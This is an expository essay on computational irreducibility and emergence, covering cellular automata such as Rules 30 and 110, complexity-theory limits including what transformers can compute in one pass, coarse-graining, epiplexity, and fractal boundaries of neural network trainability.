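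Langton's ant moves on a grid of squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then switches the square's colour and moves forward one square. Starting on an all-white grid, it wanders apparently at random for roughly 10,000 steps. It then repeats a pattern of 104 steps for ever, which carries it away in a straight line.

Zwirn writes that no one can prove this result, which seems too pessimistic for a grid that starts all white. Once the ant is repeating the pattern, it meets only squares from the last few repeats and white squares it has never visited, so it has to continue. Running the program until that point amounts to a proof. But nobody has proved that the ant ends up repeating this pattern from every starting grid with finitely many black squares.

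The ant's path from an all-white grid is not irreducible in the long run, since simple arithmetic gives its position after a trillion steps. Its path could be irreducible only from other starting grids. A long stretch of apparent randomness is weak evidence of irreducibility, as the busy beaver machine Skelet #1 showed.

### What complexity theory has proved

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length *n* of the input. One of its results, the time hierarchy theorem, states that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time, which means that some problems have no large shortcut. In Zwirn and Delahaye's example, some problems can be solved in at most about *n*² log² *n* steps, but not in about *n*².

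The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, with a time limit added. A program takes the text of another program, runs that other program on the same text for *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the text, and returns the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within *n*² steps answers differently from this one on at least one input, so no such program can do the same job. The logarithms account for the extra time needed to run one program inside another.

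Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can make a universal Turing machine much faster. A much faster machine would speed up every program it runs, including programs that the theorem proves are already nearly as fast as possible. But a universal machine can also run a program that writes 0101 forever, which is easy to predict. Universality therefore guarantees only that some runs are hard to shorten.

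In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row, its moving patterns collide in ways that can carry out any computation. Cook's construction was extremely slow, because the number of steps could grow exponentially with the length of the original computation. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a construction in which the number of steps grows only polynomially, so it is at most about a fixed power of the number in the original computation, such as its cube. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal, and Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* describes this as probably the most striking open problem of its kind.

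This, together with the time hierarchy theorem, rules out one kind of shortcut for Rule 110. In Rule 90, the work needed to find a cell's value after *t* steps grows with the number of binary digits in *t*, so a million steps need only a twenty-digit comparison. If Rule 110 had a shortcut this powerful that worked from every starting row, we could translate any computation that lasts 2ⁿ steps into a starting row and find the answer in time polynomial in *n*. The theorem proves that this is impossible for some computations, so Rule 110 has no such shortcut.

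This proves, without relying on unproved assumptions, that one simple rule is harder to predict than another. The result is weaker than irreducibility because it doesn't rule out a smaller speedup, such as a method that takes *t*^1.5 operations instead of *t*², and some starting rows may be easy to predict.

### Shortcuts that use many processors

A computer with many processors can update a whole row of an automaton at once, so it needs *t* rounds for *t* steps, however wide the rows are. Some problems allow a much larger saving. To add a million numbers, processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds instead of almost a million additions one after another.

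In complexity theory, P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in parallel, in a number of rounds bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Everything in NC is also in P. A problem in P is P-complete if we can translate every other problem in P into it, using a translation that is itself in NC. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would therefore give us one for every problem in P, and P and NC would be the same.

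Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. The problem is to find the colour of a given cell after *t* steps, given *t* and a starting row that includes every cell that could matter. If P and NC differ, no parallel method with a reasonable number of processors can find the answer in a few rounds for every starting row. A parallel method might still need only the square root of *t* rounds, because P-completeness rules out only the largest savings.

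Nobody has proved that P and NC differ. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) says that some problems in P are widely believed, but not formally proven, to be inherently sequential. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of theoretical computer science results that OpenAI released in October 2026, and none of the titles concerns this question.

### One pass of a transformer

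The same theory implies a limit on what a language model can compute in a single pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which computes weighted averages of numbers from other positions for every position in the text, then does a fixed amount of further arithmetic. Parallel processors can average *n* numbers in about log *n* rounds by adding them in pairs, so they can carry out the whole pass in very few rounds, even on a long text, provided the model stores its numbers with limited precision. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a sharper version of this limit in 2023.

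Any computation a fixed transformer does in one pass is therefore in NC. If P and NC differ, no such transformer can correctly predict Rule 110 in one pass for every starting row and every number of steps. The limit applies only as the inputs get longer. A model with 100 layers might compute a few steps in each layer, so it could predict short runs correctly, and it might have memorised some longer ones. Nobody has shown that predicting Rule 30 is P-complete, so we can't draw the same conclusion for that rule, although nobody knows a fast parallel method for predicting it.

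A language model can get around the limit by writing out each row and reading it back. To find the next cell, it looks up three earlier cells and applies a table with eight entries, which it can easily do in one pass. Following 1,000 steps from a single black cell this way means writing about a million cells. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that, with suitable weights, transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, but training may not find those weights.

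Computing every step also requires great accuracy. In Rule 30 an error never disappears, because it moves one cell to the right in each later row. If a model got one cell in a million wrong at random, it would complete a million-cell run without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

### Irreducible, undecidable or merely unsolved

A system can be undecidable without being irreducible, though people often treat the two properties as nearly the same. Azadi, for example, argues that if no algorithm can determine whether a system will ever reach some condition, the system must be irreducible from at least one starting state. A counterexample is a machine that runs a universal Turing machine very slowly. It carries out a real step only at times 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and spends the rest of its time counting. In its first million steps it does only 20 real ones, so we can find its state at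 the end by doing those 20 and filling in the counter, which is an enormous shortcut. But no algorithm can always determine whether the machine will ever halt, because the universal machine inside it can run any program.

A question can also be decidable and still have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem gives examples, all of which a program can solve if it runs for long enough. Irreducibility is about how much work it takes to reach a particular step, which makes it different from undecidability, which is about what happens over an unlimited future.

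Azadi also presents a theorem that an irreducible system has no fast solution. The proof is that a fast solution would contradict the definition of irreducibility. This is valid, but it gives no reason to think that any real system meets that definition.

It is hard to tell whether a computation is irreducible or has a shortcut that nobody has found. Zenil and colleagues ran all 2,985,984 three-state Turing machines of a certain kind on 21 inputs each, for up to 1,000 steps. When a machine had not finished on some inputs, they gave its other outputs to a program that looks for patterns in sequences. If the outputs were 3, 6, 9 and 12, then a gap, then 18, the program would fill the gap with 15. They checked the guesses by running the machines for up to 20,000 steps, and sometimes longer. A correct guess points to a shortcut, but a failure shows only that this program didn't find one.

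A shortcut may also be well hidden. Zwirn describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with an easy shortcut and rewrote it in an equivalent form that seemed to have none. Rule 30 could in principle be a disguised version of something simple, although nobody has found any sign of this.

A recent result shows how wrong experts can be about shortcuts. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about *N*² operations if done directly. The fast Fourier transform reduced this to about *N* log *N* in the 1960s, and nobody improved on that growth rate for about sixty years. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the number of basic operations needed grows roughly like *N* times the square root of log *N*.

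Experts have also expected shortcuts that don't exist. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers directly takes about *n*³ operations, and Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the best method would need only about *n*². OpenAI proved that the correct power is 9/4. For both problems, the proofs include a lower bound, which guarantees that no method of the relevant kind can do better. The lower bounds surprised Aaronson more than the new methods did, because such proofs had been so hard to find. The long failure to answer Wolfram's question about effort is therefore only modest evidence that Rule 30 has no shortcut, and someone may still find either a faster method or a proof that none exists.

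## Emergent patterns and the levels at which they can be predicted

As Simon pointed out, people seldom need to predict everything about a system. A pilot needs to know whether there will be a storm, not where each molecule of air will be. Some larger patterns in systems like Rule 30 may be easy to predict, even if there is no shortcut to an exact result. Scientists often call such patterns emergent, but they use the word for two very different claims.

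### Weak and strong emergence

A property of a whole is strongly emergent if it does not follow from the parts and their laws even in principle. It is weakly emergent if it does follow from them but can be derived only by simulating the parts. Many properties of wholes are neither. No single point is round, for example, but anyone who knows that the points of a closed curve are all the same distance from a centre can deduce that the curve is round without simulating anything.

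The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in modern science. The usual candidate is consciousness, which some philosophers think no account of the brain's parts could explain. Unexpected behaviour in a program can be weakly emergent at most, because the program's instructions, its input and any random numbers it draws determine everything it does.

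Simon took a similar view of complex systems in general. In the seventh chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he rejected the strong claim about emergence, that the parts of a system can't account for its behavior. He thought that in biology this claim would require a vital force, which is incompatible with molecular biology. He accepted a weaker claim, that parts have relations in a whole that they don't have in isolation. For example, astronomers can study gravitational attraction between two stars but not in a single isolated star. Simon remained a reductionist in principle, but admitted that deriving the properties of the whole from those of the parts is often not computationally feasible. In practice, he thought, scientists can build a nearly independent theory for each level, and other theories to explain how each level arises from the one below.

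The physicist Philip Anderson made a related argument in his 1972 article "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same simple laws, but denied that people could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. One of his examples was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Over any ordinary stretch of time it favours neither orientation, and neither do the laws of physics. A sugar molecule is much bigger and stays in one of two mirror-image forms. The laws treat both forms alike, so a chemist can't use them to work out which form a sample contains. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), "different" refers to the new summary variables and large-scale rules that scientists need for big systems, and which let them leave out most of the microscopic detail.

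### Gliders and the Game of Life

Bedau's main examples come from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented. Every cell on an endless square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours. Three live cells in a row turn into a column of three, then back into a row.

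One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, returns to the same shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The rule only turns fixed cells on and off, so it takes some work to discover that it allows moving objects. People have found many other patterns, including guns, which fire a new glider at regular intervals, and eaters, which destroy the gliders that hit them. Conway proved that streams of gliders can act as signals in a circuit, and that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation.

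Bedau calls a property of a system weakly emergent if we can derive it from complete knowledge of the parts, "but only by simulation". By simulation he means working out every local interaction, step by step. He contrasts the Game of Life with a rule he calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and live cells never die. Under this rule, a single live cell grows into a square 2*n* + 1 cells wide after *n* steps. We can therefore calculate the number of live cells without running the program. After 1,000 steps, it is 2,001², or 4,004,001.

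The R pentomino in the Game of Life has just five live cells, but it throws out debris in every direction. Bedau argues that the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. After 1,103 steps, it has settled into still and blinking objects, apart from six gliders that keep moving away.

The glider is a less clear case. We have to work through four steps to find that it moves one cell diagonally, but we can then calculate that it will move a million cells in four million steps. Even the R pentomino requires a little reasoning as well as simulation, because someone has to notice that the debris only repeats itself and that the escaping gliders will never hit anything. In 1984 Bill Gosper published a method, now known as Hashlife, that stores how each block of cells develops and reuses the result when the same block recurs. It can advance very regular patterns by trillions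 of steps but helps much less with disorderly ones. Bedau accepts that there is no sharp line and describes a spectrum from properties that are easy to derive to those that require a full simulation.

### Is emergence only in the eye of the observer?

The phrase "only by simulation" seems to describe the abilities of the person deriving the outcome. If a better mathematician could have worked out the fate of the R pentomino in a few lines, we may learn nothing about the Game of Life itself by calling that fate emergent.

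Bedau replies that the definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut, we would learn that the property had never been weakly emergent. He also imagines a calculator that makes no mistakes and works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Its answers might seem instantaneous, but it would still have to go through the same steps, because the system is computationally irreducible.

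This reply makes the definition objective but hard to apply. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible for the R pentomino. The Game of Life is universal, like Rule 110, but its universality does not imply that this one pattern of five cells lacks a shortcut. We therefore seldom know whether a property meets Bedau's definition, and "weakly emergent" often means only that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one.

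*Setting the demons loose* (2022) raises a different objection, that irreducibility rules out only the most precise predictions. A process that nobody can predict exactly may still be predictable less precisely.

Two variations on the Game of Life that Bedau describes illustrate this. In one, a live cell needs exactly three live neighbours to survive, and every pattern he describes quickly collapses into a few still or blinking objects. In the other, exactly two live neighbours are needed both for survival and for a new cell, and almost every pattern grows into a spreading, chaotic slime. After a few experiments, anyone can predict which of these will happen, though finding the exact arrangement still requires a simulation. Bedau counts even the collapse and the spreading as weakly emergent, because people learned about them from experience and did not deduce them from the rule. But they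 are still predictable in the way Simon had in mind when he compared computers to rabbits and chipmunks, although an unusual starting pattern might be an exception.

Bedau also concedes that some weak emergence is only a limit on what people can work out. If a disorderly heap of cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, the only explanation is the history of all the cells involved. When a glider gun emits the same six gliders, there is a better explanation, because the gun would have kept firing even if something had destroyed the first six, and many other arrangements of cells would have had the same effect.

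Recognising a gun also helps with prediction. One of Bedau's guns fires every 46 steps, and a cell in the path of its gliders is repeatedly alive for four steps and then dead for 42. Someone who knows this can predict that cell's state a trillion steps ahead without tracking the cells that make up the gun, provided nothing interferes.

### Why the level above is often simpler

A gun is a carefully arranged object, so it doesn't explain why large-scale prediction works so often elsewhere. Simon gave a more general reason in his eighth chapter, which is that many systems are nearly decomposable. Their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even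 out.

A building with four rooms is enough to show how this works. Rooms A and B form one pair, and C and D form the other. At each step, the two rooms in a pair exchange heat through a thin wall, so that each moves towards the other by 0.25 of the difference between them. Thick walls separate A from C and B from D, and through these each room moves by only 0.01 of the difference. If the rooms start at 24, 16, 14 and 6 degrees, their temperatures change like this:

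| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 16.00 | 14.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 21.90 | 17.90 | 12.10 | 8.10 |
| 10 | 19.09 | 19.08 | 10.92 | 10.91 |
| 100 | 15.66 | 15.66 | 14.34 | 14.34 |

The difference between A and B halves at every step because each room closes a quarter of it. After ten steps, 0.5¹⁰ of it remains, or about 0.1%. The exchange between A and B does not affect their average, which changes only through the thick walls. At each step, the two averages each move 1% of the way toward the other, so 98% of the difference between them remains. After ten steps, 0.98¹⁰ of it remains, or about 82%.

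Over a few steps, each pair therefore behaves almost as if the other did not exist. Over longer periods, only each pair's average temperature matters. The difference between the two averages starts at 10 degrees and is 10 × 0.98ᵗ after *t* steps, for any starting room temperatures that give the same two averages. If A had started at 40 degrees and B at 0, their average would still have been 20, and after ten steps each room would have been within about 0.02 degrees of its temperature in the table.

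The two averages are an example of coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a smaller set of summary variables that follow a rule of their own. Scherr's model of time-sharing similarly included the number of waiting users but not their identities. The rooms are an unusually easy case because the averages follow their rule exactly and the whole calculation is simple. In most systems, the rule for the summary variables is only approximate. The averages are also special only because the thick walls leak less heat than the thin ones. If all the walls leaked equally, the difference between the pairs would disappear as quickly as the differences inside them.

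Simon thought that systems with this structure are common because they are easier to build. In his parable, two watchmakers assemble watches from 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. One builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. The other adds one part after another, and the unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption.

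If each part carries a 1% chance of interruption, the first watchmaker finishes a unit of ten about 90% of the time. The second finishes all 1,000 parts only once in about 23,000 attempts and takes about 2,000 times as long per watch (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000). The parable plausibly describes things that evolve or that people assemble from stable pieces, but a system with a different history may not have such convenient levels.

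### A search for simpler rules

Nothing in Rule 30 or Rule 110 resembles a thick wall, since every cell interacts with its neighbours in the same way. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, investigated whether automata like these could be coarse-grained anyway. They tried all 256 rules of the simplest kind, known as the elementary rules. Their search went like this:

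1. Choose a block size, such as three cells, and treat each block as one large cell. There are eight kinds of three-cell block.
2. Run the original rule for three steps on every possible row of nine cells. This shows how each block depends on its own earlier state and on the blocks on either side.
3. Sort the kinds of block into fewer groups. For example, one group might contain only the all-black block, and the other might contain the remaining seven.
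4. Check whether the groups follow a rule of their own. If two sets of three neighbouring blocks belong to the same groups in the same order, the middle blocks they produce must also belong to the same group. If this ever fails, try another grouping or another block size.

When a grouping of cells is successful, running the original automaton and then grouping the result gives the same pattern as grouping the starting row and then running the simpler rule.

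Rule 90, in which a cell becomes black if exactly one of the two cells beside it was black, passes this test. Group the cells in twos, and call a pair odd if exactly one of its cells is black. After two steps, each cell is the XOR of the cells that were two places to its left and two places to its right, which belong to the neighbouring pairs. A pair is therefore odd after two steps exactly when one of its two neighbouring pairs was odd and the other was not, so the pairs also follow Rule 90.

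Rule 146 is more interesting because its pattern looks random. A new cell is black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left one or only the right one is. Checking all 32 possible rows of five cells shows that only an all-black row produces three black cells side by side. Those five black cells can come only from seven in the row before, and those seven only from nine. So if we divide the row into blocks of three cells and label a block black only when all its cells are black, a block will be black three steps later exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are black now.

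That is Rule 128, one of the simplest rules. It predicts that a solid black stretch loses one block from each end every three steps. A stretch of 300 black cells will therefore be gone after 150 steps, whatever surrounds it. We still can't predict the random-looking pattern around it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of information that such a grouping can discard. The first is redundant, because the blocks in a group always lead to the same later rows. The grouped description then preserves all the long-run behaviour of the original and is just as complex. The second kind affects the original's future, and its effects may spread without limit, but they never change which group a later block belongs to. In rule 146, for example, replacing a block of two black cells and a white one with an all-white block can change many later cells but never the black blocks in the grouped description.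 A complicated rule can turn into a simple one only by losing information of this second kind.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the mirror-image and colour-swapped versions of each. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse-grained version or whether their computers were too slow to find one. The search quickly becomes impractical as the blocks get larger, since there are 127 ways to sort three-cell blocks into two groups but about two billion ways to sort five-cell blocks.

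The figure of 240 makes automata sound more predictable than the search showed, because some of the simpler rules are nearly useless. In Rule 110, for instance, the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If we label five-cell blocks by whether they match this sequence, the labels obey Rule 0, under which everything turns white after one step. This prediction about a universal automaton is correct but reveals almost nothing about what the automaton is doing. Other groupings of Rule 110 keep much more detail but simplify less. With blocks of eleven cells, the best grouping reduced the 2,048 kinds of block by 463.

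Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded Rule 110 as the only elementary rule known to be irreducible, because it is universal, though universality proves less than that. Even if we accept their view, their only elementary example of an irreducible rule becoming a reducible one was the trivial reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0. They had no proof that Rule 146 was irreducible. Still, their results show that a complicated-looking pattern can contain a simple one, which refutes the idea that nobody can predict anything about such systems.

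In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) argue that the chance of finding a coarse-grained description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. This would suggest that the 16 failures came from using blocks that were too small. But larger blocks also allow more detail to be discarded, and a simpler rule may not describe anything people want to know.

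The American Physical Society reported Goldenfeld's conclusion that irreducibility is "not the right way to measure complexity", while Wolfram thought the first paper useful but not very surprising. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, goes further and argues that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. His example is the air in a room, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. The example is a good one, but the conclusion is too general. The gas law doesn't predict where any molecule will be, and nobody has found comparable variables for Rule 30.

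### What language models learned from three automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld required each simpler rule to be exactly right. A looser approach is to train a neural network to predict an automaton and test how well it does, since the network can use approximate regularities as well as exact ones. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with Rules 15, 30 and 54, training language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row that the rule produces 48 steps later.

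Each model's errors were measured by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer. A model that gives equal probability to the two possible states of every cell has a loss of one bit per cell, and a perfect model has a loss of zero. A loss curve shows how the loss changes during training.

For Rule 15, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. At each step, this rule gives each cell the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps the colour changes cancel out, so a model only has to copy each cell 48 places to the right. For Rule 30, the loss did not fall. For Rule 54, which produces small moving patterns that collide, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the researchers used more computation.

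A single loss figure would not distinguish these cases properly, because it measures only what a model still can't predict. Finzi and colleagues also wanted to measure how much the model had learned, so they divided the information in the data into two parts. Given a time limit *T*, they consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within that time, and choose the one that minimises

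|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's probabilities. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity, which measures structure, and the second time-bounded entropy, which measures apparent randomness.

A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can specify that each side is equally likely. A million digits of 010101 have very little of either. Of the three automata, Rule 15 had little structure and little randomness, Rule 30 had little structure and as much randomness as possible, and Rule 54 had a lot of structure and a moderate amount of randomness.

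This result depends on the time limit. Without one, a short program could apply Rule 30 to the starting row 48 times and get every cell right, leaving no randomness. With a tight enough limit, the best program may be one that treats each cell as a coin toss. The measure therefore depends on the observer. Bedau wanted his definition to avoid this dependence, but it is useful to someone who has to make a prediction with limited resources.

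Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Their simpler method takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a model's loss falls steadily from 64 bits per row to 40 over a million rows, that area is a triangle of ½ × 24 × 1,000,000, or 12 million bits. The estimate is zero if the loss never falls and very small if it drops almost at once. Finzi and colleagues warn that this method is not rigorous. It usually gives figures several times larger than their stricter method, in which one network learns from another, but the two methods mostly rank data in the same order.

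Any computer can work out the Rule 30 answer in a moment, since it takes only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. The failure shows only that these models, trained in this way and required to give the final row directly, learned no useful pattern. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues found that a transformer could learn to predict eight steps of Rule 30 about as well as possible. The result for 48 steps is consistent with the rule having no useful large-scale pattern, but a different model, or one trained for longer, might still learn one.

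An experiment with Rule 54 tested the effect of extra computation. One model had to predict the final row directly, while another could write out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its estimated epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. This model had probably learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly. The direct model didn't have enough computation to do that, so it presumably had to learn about the moving patterns and their collisions, which takes a longer program but less computation per prediction.

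Finzi and colleagues inferred this from the measurements and did not identify the moving patterns inside the network. If they are right, a model may need to learn more than the rule that produced its data, because it can't carry out all the steps. They therefore propose that a process shows emergence if two observers with different time limits find about the same amount of structure in one step, but over many steps the observer with less time finds more, and the gap keeps growing as the system gets larger. They expect the Game of Life to meet this definition but have not proved it.

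The same measure can compare kinds of data with no known rule. In tests, ordinary text from the web had more epiplexity than records of chess games, and a set of small images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was apparent randomness, such as the exact values of individual pixels.

### A shorter description that still predicts

Krakauer and colleagues propose a test that they consider necessary but not sufficient for any claim of emergence. Some description of the system in terms of coarse-grained variables must be shorter than the full description and still predict what the system will do. In their example, a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and a full description would need the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics replaces all this with bulk properties such as mass and pressure, and engineers can use it without referring to molecules.

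A glider passes the test easily, because its position, direction and current shape (one of four) are enough to predict its path across an empty grid. The averages of the paired rooms and the solid black stretches in Rule 146 also pass. Rule 30 has not passed so far. The sequence that Rule 110 never produces technically passes, since the description is extremely short and always right. The test therefore works only if we also specify what we want to predict.

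Bedau requires that there be no shortcut from the parts to the property, while Krakauer and colleagues require a shorter description that can partly replace the detailed one. The final arrangement of debris from an R pentomino may be emergent in his sense but not in theirs. The two approaches are compatible when predicting the exact details requires a simulation but the large-scale behaviour follows its own rule, as with the spreading slime. For prediction, theirs is the more useful test, because anyone who claims something is emergent has to produce a description that other people can check.

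Krakauer and colleagues apply the test to language models, where researchers have often used "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly or that nobody trained for. They argue that performance alone can't establish emergence in a trained system, because training adjusts every part individually and may have built the ability in. To show emergence, researchers would have to find summary variables inside the network that predict its behaviour without using the individual weights.

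One possible case is a transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which would be a much more compact basis for choosing legal moves than a list of past games. But Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network relied on this representation. They also cite a later study which concluded that the supposed model of the board was a large collection of heuristics, in which case it may not compress much.

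## Why a trained network's behaviour cannot be read off its training rule

John Conway chose the rule that every cell in the Game of Life follows, but people still needed years to discover many of its consequences. The designers of a neural network choose a procedure that searches for a rule to turn inputs into outputs, so their choices determine its behaviour less directly than Conway's did.

### What the designer writes and what training fills in

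Training repeats one small calculation. If *w* stands for all the weights and the loss *L*(*w*) measures the network's errors on its examples, each step replaces *w* with

*w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*).

The gradient, ∇*L*, shows, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of the step.

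Suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies the input, and is trained on a single example, in which an input of 2 should give 6. The loss is (2*w* − 6)² and the gradient is 8(*w* − 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984. Each step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3, so we can tell without running the training that the weight will approach 3.

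The designer of a real network chooses its architecture (how many units it has and how they connect), the training examples, the loss and the update rule, but not the weights. The programmer who wrote the instruction to subtract *y* from *r* in Hoare's division program had a reason for it and could explain what would go wrong without it. Most weights have no such reason behind them. Each weight is the sum of thousands of small corrections, and each correction depended on the values of all the other weights at the time.

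The loss is also a much weaker specification than the ones Hoare had in mind, because it only scores the network's behaviour on the training examples. Many sets of weights can do equally well on those examples and behave differently on other inputs, and the update formula doesn't show which of them training will reach.

### Chaos and the border of successful training

Part of the difficulty is that small changes can have large effects. The standard illustration is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *rx*(1 − *x*). If *r* is 2, a start of 0.3 leads to 0.42, 0.4872 and 0.4997, and every other start between 0 and 1 also leads towards 0.5. If *r* is 4, two starts that differ by one millionth soon have nothing in common:

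| Steps | First start | Second start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 |

A deterministic process is chaotic if its values stay within fixed limits but tiny differences between starting points grow roughly exponentially. Here these differences double at each step on average, so measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

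Chaos differs from irreducibility, because this map is chaotic but has a shortcut. If the start is sin²*θ*, the value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿ*θ*). Each extra step requires another binary digit of *θ*, so the formula is of little use to someone who knows the start only approximately. Averages, however, are easy to predict. From almost every start, about 20% of the values will be below 0.1 in the long run. Simon discussed chaos in the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* and remarked that understanding a chaotic system does not mean being able to predict it. The logistic map is an example, since it is very well understood.

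Turing was right that digital computers don't let tiny physical errors grow, but chaos can still arise in the calculation. Gradient descent, the repeated update above, can be chaotic even with two weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and an input of 1 should give 1. If both weights start at the same value *w*, they stay equal, and with a learning rate of 1 each step replaces *w* with 3*w* − 2*w*³. If we write *w* as √2 sin *θ*, the next value is √2 sin 3*θ*, so small differences in *θ* triple at every step. Nobody would deliberately choose such a high learning rate, and at 0.1 the weights settle at 1 from any ordinary positive start.

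Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, studied the border between learning rates that work and those that don't. He trained a 272-weight network with one hidden layer of 16 units on 272 random examples, usually for 500 steps. He gave the two layers separate learning rates and tried a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of combinations, with the same starting weights and data each time. He coloured each combination blue if training converged and red if it diverged, then zoomed in on the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

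The border was fractal, with new detail appearing at every magnification over more than ten powers of ten. Near it, two learning rates that agree to many decimal places can lead to opposite results. The border was also fractal with a different type of unit, with a single example, and with random batches of examples. The result for random batches surprised him because he had expected the randomness to blur the fine detail. A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, and a curve so crinkled that it nearly fills an area has a dimension close to 2. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on transformers, the dimensions of his borders ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

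This experiment used small networks, and it doesn't show that all training is chaotic. Far from the border, a small change in the learning rate usually makes little difference to whether training succeeds. Part of the border is not fractal, because when the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the last layer learns, and a formula describes what happens. But Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings tend to lie close to the edge of instability, so designers who look for them move towards the region where prediction is hardest.

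He had suspected a fractal because training repeats a function, and mathematicians draw fractals such as the Mandelbrot set by repeating a simple function and marking where the results stay bounded. He was reasoning by analogy, and nobody had derived the result. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) later showed that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss produced fractal borders once the ripple was strong enough to spoil the loss's bowl shape. The paper still calls for a theory to predict when a border will be fractal and how crinkled it will be.

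### Wolfram's claim that training exploits irreducible computation

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram gives a more sweeping explanation of why trained networks are hard to understand. He argues that training usually picks out pieces of complicated, irreducible computation that happen to give the right results, rather than building an orderly mechanism. He thinks irreducibility also helps training, because it makes the effects of changes random enough that most dead ends have a way out. If he is right, we can usually trace what a network does step by step but can't explain why it works.

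Wolfram's evidence comes from toy models called rule arrays, which are like cellular automata except that each cell at each step can follow either of two rules, such as Rule 4 and Rule 146. The choice of rule at each place is a crude stand-in for a weight. To train an array, he switches the rule at a random place, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats. One of his goals was a pattern that grows from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The method easily found arrays that did this. Different random changes led to different arrays, most of which looked like a tangle. An engineer could reach the goal by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the search normally misses this solution.

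These models show that a blind search can find solutions no engineer would design, but not that the solutions are irreducible. Wolfram infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the arrays look, which is a poor guide, since Rule 158 also looks complicated but is easy to predict. Irreducibility also concerns how the work of predicting a system grows with the number of steps, whereas each of these arrays has a fixed size.

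The arrays also learn differently from real networks. Wolfram tried making the single best change at each step, the closest equivalent to gradient descent. When the task was to reproduce a simple numerical function, this method got stuck from almost every starting array. Gradient descent works much better on real networks, so randomness from irreducible computation may not explain why their training succeeds.

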